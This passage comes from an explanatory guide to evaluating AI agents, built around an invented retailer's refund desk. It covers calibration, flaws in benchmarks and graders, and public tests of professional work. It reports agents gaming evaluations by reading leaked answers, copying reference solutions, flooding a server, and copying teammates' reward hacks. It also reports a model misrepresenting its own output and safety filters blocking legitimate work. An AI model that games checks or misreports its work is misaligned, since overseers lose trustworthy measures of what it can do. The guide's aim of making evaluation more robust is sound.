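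Recalibration can't repair poor discrimination, though. At a 96.9% success rate, the refund agent gets about 62 of 2,000 monthly requests wrong. Suppose the retailer sends staff the 200 requests in which the agent is least confident. If these include 40 of the 62 mistakes, 22 remain, and staff make about six of their own, so the total falls to about 28. If confidence is unrelated to success, the 200 requests include only about six of the agent's mistakes. Staff avoid those but make about six of their own, so the total stays at about 62 and the retailer has spent £400 on reviews without reducing mistakes.

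The available evidence for customer service is closer to the bad scenario. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident cases was no better than keeping cases at random for most models, though it was modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The same selection worked for more of the models on GAIA. The τ-bench result rests on only 26 cases, so the retailer should test its own agent before ruling out selection by confidence.

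Asking the agent to look for mistakes may help. When Kaddour and colleagues told three models to find bugs before giving an estimate, all three became less overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for wrong solutions than for right ones, although the study was too small to rule out chance. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered all its estimates by about the same amount, which recalibration would have done with less work.

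The type of request is a better signal of mistakes than stated confidence, and the retailer already has it. In its test, the 80 rare or expensive requests a month accounted for about 24 of the 62 mistakes. If staff handled all 80 as accurately as they handle other requests, the monthly total would fall to about 40, and the retailer would pay for only 80 reviews. It could then test whether confidence helps find the remaining mistakes.

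Ordinary software should apply the escalation threshold, because models differ widely in when they choose to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked them whether to act on it or escalate. Some usually acted even when the likely accuracy was not much above 50%, while others usually escalated at 90%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review and let it reason for longer, the share of its decisions that matched the cheapest choice rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Code in the agent harness would make that choice every time by comparing the estimated accuracy with the threshold, provided the estimate was sound.

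When the agent escalates also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that when staff took over requests beyond the agent's abilities, customers were about as satisfied as when staff handled the whole conversation. When staff took over because the customer was already frustrated, ratings fell by 0.93 points and more customers had to contact the company again. The refund agent should therefore escalate as soon as it has looked up the order and read the policy, rather than argue with the customer first.

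### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The Princeton group based its finding that reliability lags behind accuracy on an overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

These two ranges aren't directly comparable. An agent that states 50% confidence on every task gets a Brier score of 0.75, even though that figure doesn't help predict whether it will succeed, and nearly every agent scores above 0.84 on robustness. The overall score therefore has little room to rise. It also depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its success rate, and the Brier score accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores. Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.9 across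 the 15 agents.

The individual metrics are more informative than their average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of the Princeton measures but reports each one separately and sets minimum scores before testing begins. Reliability's lag behind accuracy is also easier to see on particular tasks. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

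Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability measurements help distinguish agents with the same success rate until accuracy is nearly perfect, at which point an agent would be reliable anyway. At an 80% success rate, for example, outcome consistency can range from 0.36, if the agent fails a fifth of the time on every case, to 1, if it always fails on the same fifth of cases. At 97%, it can't be below 0.88, so agents can differ much less on this metric.

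They add that agents will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder tests. This is less convincing for a company, because its refund requests won't get harder each time a better model comes out. If the agent handles 97% of requests correctly, the retailer learns more from finding out which requests fail, and how much damage those failures do, than from a consistency score.

The strongest evidence against a general lag comes from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), in which agents had to find the component responsible for a failure in a large online service. GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted 90 cases three times. With Sol, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the harness, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the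 gain in accuracy therefore came from Sol solving every time the cases that Luna had solved only sometimes. By the Princeton formula, outcome consistency would have risen from about 0.70 to 0.93.

Other studies also found that models differ in consistency. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved the tasks within their ability more consistently on every test except HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. In *CausalDS* (2026), a data analysis test, models differed much more in how many tasks they passed in all three runs than in how many they passed at least once.

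But agents still often fail to repeat their successes on more open-ended work. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which tests agents on physics research, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 50% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 18% in all three. For Kimi K3, the figures were 40% and 4%.

These studies suggest that consistency improves with capability when a task has a clear answer and the agent can find the evidence for it, but improves more slowly when there are many ways to proceed. In the Princeton results, reliability likewise improved more on customer service than on GAIA. That is encouraging for refunds, but Bi and colleagues compared only two models in one field and didn't measure whether the agents could detect their own errors. The newest models on the Princeton dashboard date from May 2026, so it doesn't yet cover the generation that did well at fault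 diagnosis.

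## How can an evaluation give a wrong answer?

A flawed test can produce a misleading score. If 3% of the retailer's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 97%, and the retailer will expect 60 mistakes a month that won't happen. A test can also be too lenient and pass refunds that a customer or an accountant would reject.

Published tests often have such faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns the known problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular tests. One part of the checklist covers task validity: an agent can solve a case if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Another covers outcome validity: a pass shows that the agent solved the case. Seven of the ten tests had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

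### Faulty cases and answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of the 50 airline cases out of their study, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of error in those cases. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required an action that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-cancellable flight, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Some requests were ambiguous, and others were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

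τ-bench also had a flaw that made agents look better. In 38% of the airline cases, the customer asks for something the agent can't grant, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that does nothing at all. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent running GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

The retailer could easily make this mistake. If a stranger asks to change the email address on someone else's account, an agent that does nothing passes because the address stays the same. The test case should therefore also require the agent to reply, either refusing the change or asking for proof of identity.

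Another common fault is a test that checks for something the instructions never mention. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and repaired or removed 480 of them. Of these, 141 had this fault. One task told the agent to fall back on a folder's name when reporting an app. Two agents gave the folder's name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

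A test case that works when it is written can also stop working later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that part of the test by 28 percentage points. The retailer's test copy doesn't depend on outside websites, but the retailer's policy will change. If the supervisor limit rises from £100 to £150, every case with an amount between those limits needs a new answer key.

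### Faulty graders

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some calculations involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced the expected figure exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Both changes contributed to the increase, so it doesn't show how much the grading alone had lowered the score.

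In several METR tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, and models that ignored them did better. A company comparing models on those tasks could have chosen a model that was worse at following instructions.

Lenient graders are harder to notice because people seldom investigate a pass. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) gives an example from WebArena, a test of web browsing. When asked how long a route takes, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked it correct although the answer was 63 minutes.

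*Veritas* (2026) shows how common grader errors are by running selected right and wrong answers through the official graders of several tests. In DeepSWE, a programming test, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing. In Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In MCP-Atlas, the LLM judge gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. The graders were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient.

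A broken tool can mislead both the agent and the grader. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical test in which a tool reported saving a record without saving it, and the grader relied on that report. A test payment tool that confirmed refunds without creating them would cause the same problem for the retailer. Running the reference solution would expose the fault, because that solution would also leave no refund in the database.

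### Faulty harnesses

A defect in the harness can make one model look better than another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested two models on data analysis, and the newer one scored nine points higher. Before reporting the result, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to use LIMIT to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

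Harness problems turn up in many failed runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser, a missing file or unavailable software. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but harness problems sometimes do. For example, an agent that Princeton tested failed every task involving an Excel file because its harness lacked one software component.

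The retailer has to separate defects in the agent harness from defects in the test equipment. If the agent harness crashes, the run counts as a real failure, because customers would experience the same crash. If the test copy of the payment system crashes, the retailer should repair it and repeat every affected run, including those the agent passed, because repeating only the failures would give the agent extra chances to pass.

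### Leaked answers and cheating

An agent with broad access may find the answer instead of working it out. Princeton found three weaknesses in its harness for GAIA. The harness kept each correct answer in a file that the agent could open. The paths to attached files contained the test's name, so the agent could tell it was working on a well-known test. The agent could also use its web browser to visit sites that host the answers, and did so in many cases. The researchers removed the answers from the file and the name from the paths, and blocked the common answer sites. A similar leak occurred in Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude read the history of earlier runs.

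Leaks can inflate a score considerably. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of its original successes had depended on access to the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues found that test cases had leaked into the worked examples in the instructions of an agent supplied with τ-bench. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

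An agent can also satisfy the grader without doing the work. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes cases from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. In one test, agents had to take a server offline by exploiting a particular vulnerability. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. In another, o4-mini's changes for five of 498 programming tasks passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

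CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, but attempts were much more common. The tested models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding loopholes. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out that for measurement, it doesn't matter whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule. If it passed in a way that wouldn't work on the job, the result doesn't predict its performance there.

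The most reliable defence is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Dan and colleagues let the agent's workspace connect only to the model. They also now copy the agent's changes to a clean machine and grade them there instead of in the workspace, where an agent could replace the program that runs the tests with one that always prints "PASSED".

A refund agent that can't browse the web or run code has fewer shortcuts, but it may still have some. Suppose the grader accepts any refund above £100 if the record is marked "approved", and the agent can edit that field. The agent could pay a £240 refund, mark it as approved and pass. The grader should check that a supervisor made the entry, and the retailer should also make sure the agent can't edit that field in real use.

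### Differences between the test and real work

Models may act differently when they recognise a test. For example, they might follow rules more carefully than they would at work, or look for a way to satisfy the grader. The retailer can remove obvious clues, such as customers named "Test User 7" or a payment database with only 200 orders. It can't be sure it has found every clue, so it should also compare test transcripts with transcripts from real requests once it has some.

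An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees the work of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received programming problems that included a faulty test. The agent could pass that test with code that the instructions forbade, submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

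Lone agents also cheated more often when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted (30 of 68, compared with four of 68 without that sentence). Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may not apply to office work. Even so, a company that plans to use a team of agents should test the team, because tests of a single agent may not show how the team behaves.

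Suppose agents at the refund desk can read notes on earlier refunds. One note shows that an agent refunded two broken £60 pans separately, which kept each payment under the £100 limit, and the payment system accepted both. The retailer should add some test cases that include a note like this and check whether the agent also splits the refund.

### Tests that wear out

Tests lose their value as models improve. One reason is saturation, which happens when agents pass nearly every solvable case. The score can then hardly rise, even if the next model is much better. Another reason is that models learn from enormous amounts of public text. If this text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may pass from memory.

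Faulty problems in a benchmark can hold down the scores of capable agents, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. An agent that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

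OpenAI then checked whether models had seen the test before. It used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to do this. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

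OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later retracted that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. Claude Opus 5 already solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version by Dan and colleagues, so that version is close to saturation.

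The retailer's cases are less likely to end up in a model's training data, provided the retailer keeps them private and its AI supplier doesn't train on its data. Saturation isn't a problem for a handover, since the retailer wants an agent that passes every case. Anthropic suggests keeping cases the agent already passes as a regression suite, which engineers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken.

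But the 200 hidden cases also become a less reliable test once engineers have studied the failures and adjusted the agent. The retailer should then draw new cases from the latest month's requests.

### A short audit

The invented retailer can find most of these faults with a few checks. The do-nothing agent and the one that escalates everything are simple scripts without a language model.

| Check | Expected result | What another result suggests |
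|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution for each case | It passes all 200 | A wrong answer key, a broken tool or a grader that is too strict |
| Run an agent that does nothing | It fails all 200 | Cases that reward inaction |
| Run an agent that escalates everything | It passes only cases where escalation is acceptable | A grader that doesn't check whether escalation was needed |
| Have a second person solve 40 cases | The answers match the key | Missing instructions, an unclear policy or a wrong key |
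| Read about 100 failed and 100 passed runs | The verdicts are fair | Any of the faults above, a leak or a shortcut |

Dan and colleagues applied the same standard to their repaired test. The reference solution passes all 642 tasks, and an empty solution fails all of them. When they rewrote a task's instructions, they gave the new version to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the new wording only if the engineer's solution passed. The retailer's second person should likewise see only what the agent sees, because someone who knows more may fill gaps in the instructions from memory.

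Reading transcripts reveals faults in tasks that are hard to spot from the tasks alone. Dan and colleagues had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and solution, and a human auditor confirmed 161 tasks for further review. Reading transcripts of failed runs added another 39. If a strong model fails a task every time, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first.

It can be hard to decide whether a failure is the agent's fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a useful rule. The agent is at fault if it ignores a clearly stated requirement. If it would have had to guess what the grader wanted, the test case is faulty, even if the agent also made other mistakes.

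Language models can help with the reading. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several models, giving them the intended solution, and having people check what they flag. People need to check because the models raise false alarms. In the audits by Dan and colleagues, 43 of the 200 flagged tasks needed no change.

Reading only the failed runs biases the result, because it uncovers faults in the evaluation that lower the agent's score and misses those that raise it. Each round of repairs then pushes the score up. The retailer should also read a random sample of passed runs, each from a different case, and apply every repair to the staff's results as well as the agent's.

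Reading the runs and solving the cases takes about 12 hours at three minutes each. Even if all 100 passed runs in the check are correct, up to about 3% of the agent's passes could still be wrong. For an agent with a measured success rate of 96.9%, that would mean about 120 mistakes a month instead of 62. If the decision depends on a difference that small, the retailer needs to check several hundred more passes by hand.

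## What do public tests of professional work show?

Several organisations publish scores for AI agents on professional work, but those scores depend heavily on the test. Between September and November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9% on one test and 74% on another. The invented retailer therefore has to measure an agent's success rate itself, even though looking it up would save a lot of work.

### Where the work comes from

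Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork, a freelance hiring site. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. In one, the agent has to remodel an engagement ring with a differently cut stone and produce realistic pictures of it. Three people compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

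When Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports give 16.1% because evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for the newest model, or about 99 projects. With 240 projects, that figure has a margin of error of about six points.

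OpenAI's GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, tests agents on tasks based on the typical work of professionals in 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. Experts compare the agent's output with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official result as of February 2026. It won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. Newer models often appear on GDPval-AA, an independent version in which a language model compares two agents' outputs. This version ranks agents but doesn't compare them with people.

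Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, runs a test called APEX-Agents. Professionals in investment banking, consulting and corporate law wrote its 480 tasks and supplied files with each one, many of them irrelevant. In one task, the agent must decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law. A language model checks the answer against a list of facts. The best score in February was 30%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. Mercor had also released version 1.1 of the test by then, so the rise may not be entirely due to better models.

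The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose fields where the best models could earn a high return and left out others, such as government and insurance (*GDPx*, 2026). Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

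They criticise both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another broad test, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. The faulty graders that the *Veritas* audit found in Agents' Last Exam are a more serious problem for anyone relying on its scores.

Two narrower tests are also useful. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers six kinds of office work, including customer support, and uses code to check the final state of the records. It is the closest of these tests to a refund desk. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes 50 tax assignments, each with a typical client's disorganized returns, receipts and letters.

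The table compares Opus 5.5's results on five of these tests.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax returns, reviews and advice | The agent meets at least 95% of a task's criteria | 9.2% |
| GDPx | Specialist work in 11 fields | Varies by field; normally all or nothing in law and finance | 12.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | People judge the result at least as good as the freelancer's | 21.3% |
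| AutomationBench | Office workflows using 47 tools | The records end up as required | 42.5% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | A language model confirms the facts in a rubric | 73.5% |

### Why the scores differ so much

The type of work explains part of the spread in scores. Most RLI projects involve video, 3D models or design, which models handle less well than text, while about 90% of APEX-Agents tasks need only a written answer. But Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% on Mercor's accounting test and 9.2% on Surge AI's tax test, although the two professions are closely related.

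Strict grading can produce a gap of that size. Suppose a task has 40 criteria and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, it would score 90% on average. Under Surge AI's rule, it would have to meet at least 38 of the 40 to pass, which would happen about 22% of the time.

Grading without partial credit makes sense for tax advice. In one assignment, a woman who has moved out of her condo asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Both dates qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but she would lose it if the sale were delayed past August 2027. Opus mentioned that deadline in all five attempts, while OpenAI's Astra mentioned it in none. With partial credit, Astra might have lost only a few marks for an omission that could cost the client a lot of money.

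The grading method can also change which model ranks first. Anthropic lists two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on a rubric, but Opus 5.5 comes out slightly ahead in head-to-head comparisons of their work.

The RLI relies on people because an LLM judge proved too generous. The Center for AI Safety built a judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, the judge was far off:

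| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed that model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right software. The judge was still useful for comparing AI models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order, but not for estimating how many projects a client would accept. The retailer faces the same risk if it measures its judge's mistakes on one agent and then switches to a newer model.

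Human verdicts on the RLI deserve some caution too. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But when the index began, even the best agent failed 97.5% of projects. Two evaluators who failed projects at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time, so the reported figure doesn't show that evaluators could agree on which projects succeeded.

Some tests are hard by design. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would rarely solve, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law at launch. Mercor used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear whether the resulting tasks still represent ordinary work. If the invented retailer tested its agent only on requests that the agent usually gets wrong, the agent would score below 50% while still handling 97% of customers correctly. A low score on tasks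 chosen this way leaves room to measure future models, but it doesn't mean that agents fail at most of the profession's daily work.

Scores also depend on the harness. In the first RLI runs, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% even after the organisers extended the time limit and added software, so newer models probably account for much of the rise.

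Safety filters also make the models harder to compare. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lose points on GDPx because their filters sometimes block work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields, and they think either ranking is defensible. The ranking that includes the blocked tasks is more useful to a company that needs help with cybersecurity, since its staff would run into the same filters. When Zapier tested Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, an older model, Opus 5, filled in where the filters intervened, so the score reflects the work of both models.

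### Do rising scores mean that agents can take over jobs?

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents wouldn't show that agents can do whole jobs. In all three tests, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and delivers one result. It never has to find out what a client meant, or revise a draft after the client changes her mind. GDPval and the RLI also supply only the material the task needs, and none of the three requires the agent to consider a company's wider policies and plans. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change jobs rather than remove them. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

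Others draw stronger conclusions from the results. The Center for AI Safety describes the RLI's trend as a direct measure of how quickly remote work is being automated. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the jump to 41.3% alone establishes that the model can do work that used to be impossible for AI. The best RLI score did rise more than sixteenfold in about 13 months. Freelancers also often work from a written brief, so the RLI's self-contained projects resemble their work more closely than they would resemble an office job.

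Workers also report handing work over to AI outside laboratory tests. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, one in five workers said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team used to give a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, at 7.1%. Epoch AI acknowledges that losing one task to AI is different from losing a job.

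Brand and Burnham agree that progress on these tests should come with greater usefulness. The disagreement is over how far a score applies beyond the tested projects, and their caution about that seems justified. The RLI draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work with direct client contact, including customer service, so even an agent that completed all 240 projects would not have been tested on that kind of work.

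A newer test by Epoch AI supports the same caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general capabilities. Epoch is only one employer, and another might set a lower standard or have easier work. But at Epoch, choosing the highest-ranked model would not have been enough to meet the standard.

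The length of a job doesn't help much in predicting whether agents can do it either. On the RLI, agents don't do worse on projects that took the freelancers longer, so METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, don't fit this work. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

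### Most work has no public test

For many occupations, nobody publishes a relevant score. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. A language model matched the tests' prompts to O*NET tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

By that measure, 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. The tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Those 208 occupations have between four and five covered tasks each on average, out of roughly 20. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

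Public tests have the best coverage where total wages are highest and AI seems most applicable. They cover many of a lawyer's tasks but hardly any of a legal secretary's or a court clerk's. They cover at least one task in 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations, a group that includes customer service staff, but in only six of 22 sales occupations.

The true coverage is higher than these figures, because Mercor chose the 29 tests, limited the number per field and left out any that models had nearly mastered. Mercor calls the results provisional. But five prompts is a low threshold, and far too few to measure a success rate.

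Mercor has a commercial reason to point out gaps, since its experts write test and training tasks for AI developers. Other companies behind these tests also have commercial interests. Scale AI, which runs the RLI with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Surge AI both sell data to AI developers. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 14 data companies that supplied its tasks. OpenAI sells the models it tests on GDPval, and Zapier sells workflow automation.

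None of this makes the scores wrong, and these companies already employ the experts needed to write good tasks. Their commercial interests may affect which tasks they choose more than how they grade them. A company that sells training data benefits when a test shows that models still fail at something they could learn from its data. If developers then buy similar tasks for training, their models may improve faster on that company's test than at the profession's work as a whole.

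### What a published score can do for the refund desk

The retailer can use published scores to decide which models to try. It should start with AutomationBench, the test whose work and grading most resemble its own. In Anthropic's November comparison, the top scores were 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2, 42.5% for Opus 5.5 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

The retailer should shortlist three or four models rather than pick the first name on the list. Different models lead the RLI, GDPx, APEX-Agents and AutomationBench, and small gaps mean little. On the RLI, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project. The shortlist should include a cheaper model, because Sonnet 5.5 did at least as well on APEX-Agents as the more expensive Opus 5.5. The retailer can run all the shortlisted models on its small development set and keep the 200 hidden cases for the agent it chooses.

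Even a new set of similar questions can change how models rank. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information online, and Mercor has extended it with new questions from its own experts. The table shows the five models Mercor lists.

| Model | Original test | Extended test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
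| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 are about six points apart on the original test and 26 points apart on the extended one, where their ranking is reversed. The new questions may be harder, or the models' training data may have included some of the original answers. In either case, a company that chose between the two by their original scores would have picked the model that did worse on the extended test.

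Published scores also show trends. A jump like the one on the RLI in November gives the retailer a reason to test newer models, and to include the gift card and split payment requests it had decided to leave to staff. The retailer has already done most of what Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends, which is to choose tasks that people regularly do at work, try AI on them and repeat the exercise as models improve.

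The retailer can't work out its own agent's error rate from a published score. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, but that doesn't mean it would get 46% of refunds wrong, because the retailer's requests are probably simpler and its agent would have different instructions and tools. Likewise, the retailer couldn't rely on a 97% score on a public test to predict 60 mistakes a month. Sierra's τ-knowledge also covers customer service, but knowing how well an agent searches a bank's documents is little help in predicting whether it will refund the right item.

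The mistakes found in these tests also differ from the ones that matter to the retailer. In the RLI's early results, agents mostly failed because their work looked amateurish or was incomplete, with videos that broke off early or files that wouldn't open. The retailer needs to know how often its agent pays twice, pays a stranger or claims to have paid when it hasn't, which no test of freelance design work measures.

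According to Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench*, the company first built the test to choose models for its own products because existing tests didn't measure whether a model could do the work Zapier cared about.

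## When is the evidence good enough to hand over the work?

The invented retailer's staff get about 60 of 2,000 monthly requests wrong. Based on its test results, the agent would get about 62 wrong. Before handing over any work, the retailer has to know what those mistakes cost and whether it can stop the agent when something goes wrong.

### What the mistakes cost

Suppose a wrong refund costs £40 on average, including staff time to put it right and the occasional lost customer. The staff's 60 mistakes then cost £2,400 a month. Now imagine an agent that makes only 40 mistakes, two of which are £5,000 refunds to strangers:

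38 × £40 + 2 × £5,000 = £11,520

This agent has a lower error rate than the staff (2% against 3%), but its mistakes cost nearly five times as much.

Labour matters too. If a request costs £2 in staff time and 30p with the agent, handing over all 2,000 saves £3,400 a month. As long as every mistake costs £40, the retailer breaks even at:

(£2,400 + £3,400) / £40 = 145 mistakes a month

That is a success rate of about 93%. The offline test put the real agent's mistakes at between 25 and 99 a month, so the retailer would probably save money even at 99. The test is too small to show whether the agent is more accurate than the staff. How much testing a company needs depends on the threshold the agent has to meet, and the company should write that threshold down before it sees the results.

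At 145 mistakes the retailer would break even, but more than twice as many customers would get the wrong result as with the staff. A retailer that doesn't want its service to get worse also needs to require that the agent make no more mistakes than the staff.

### Limits that no average can offset

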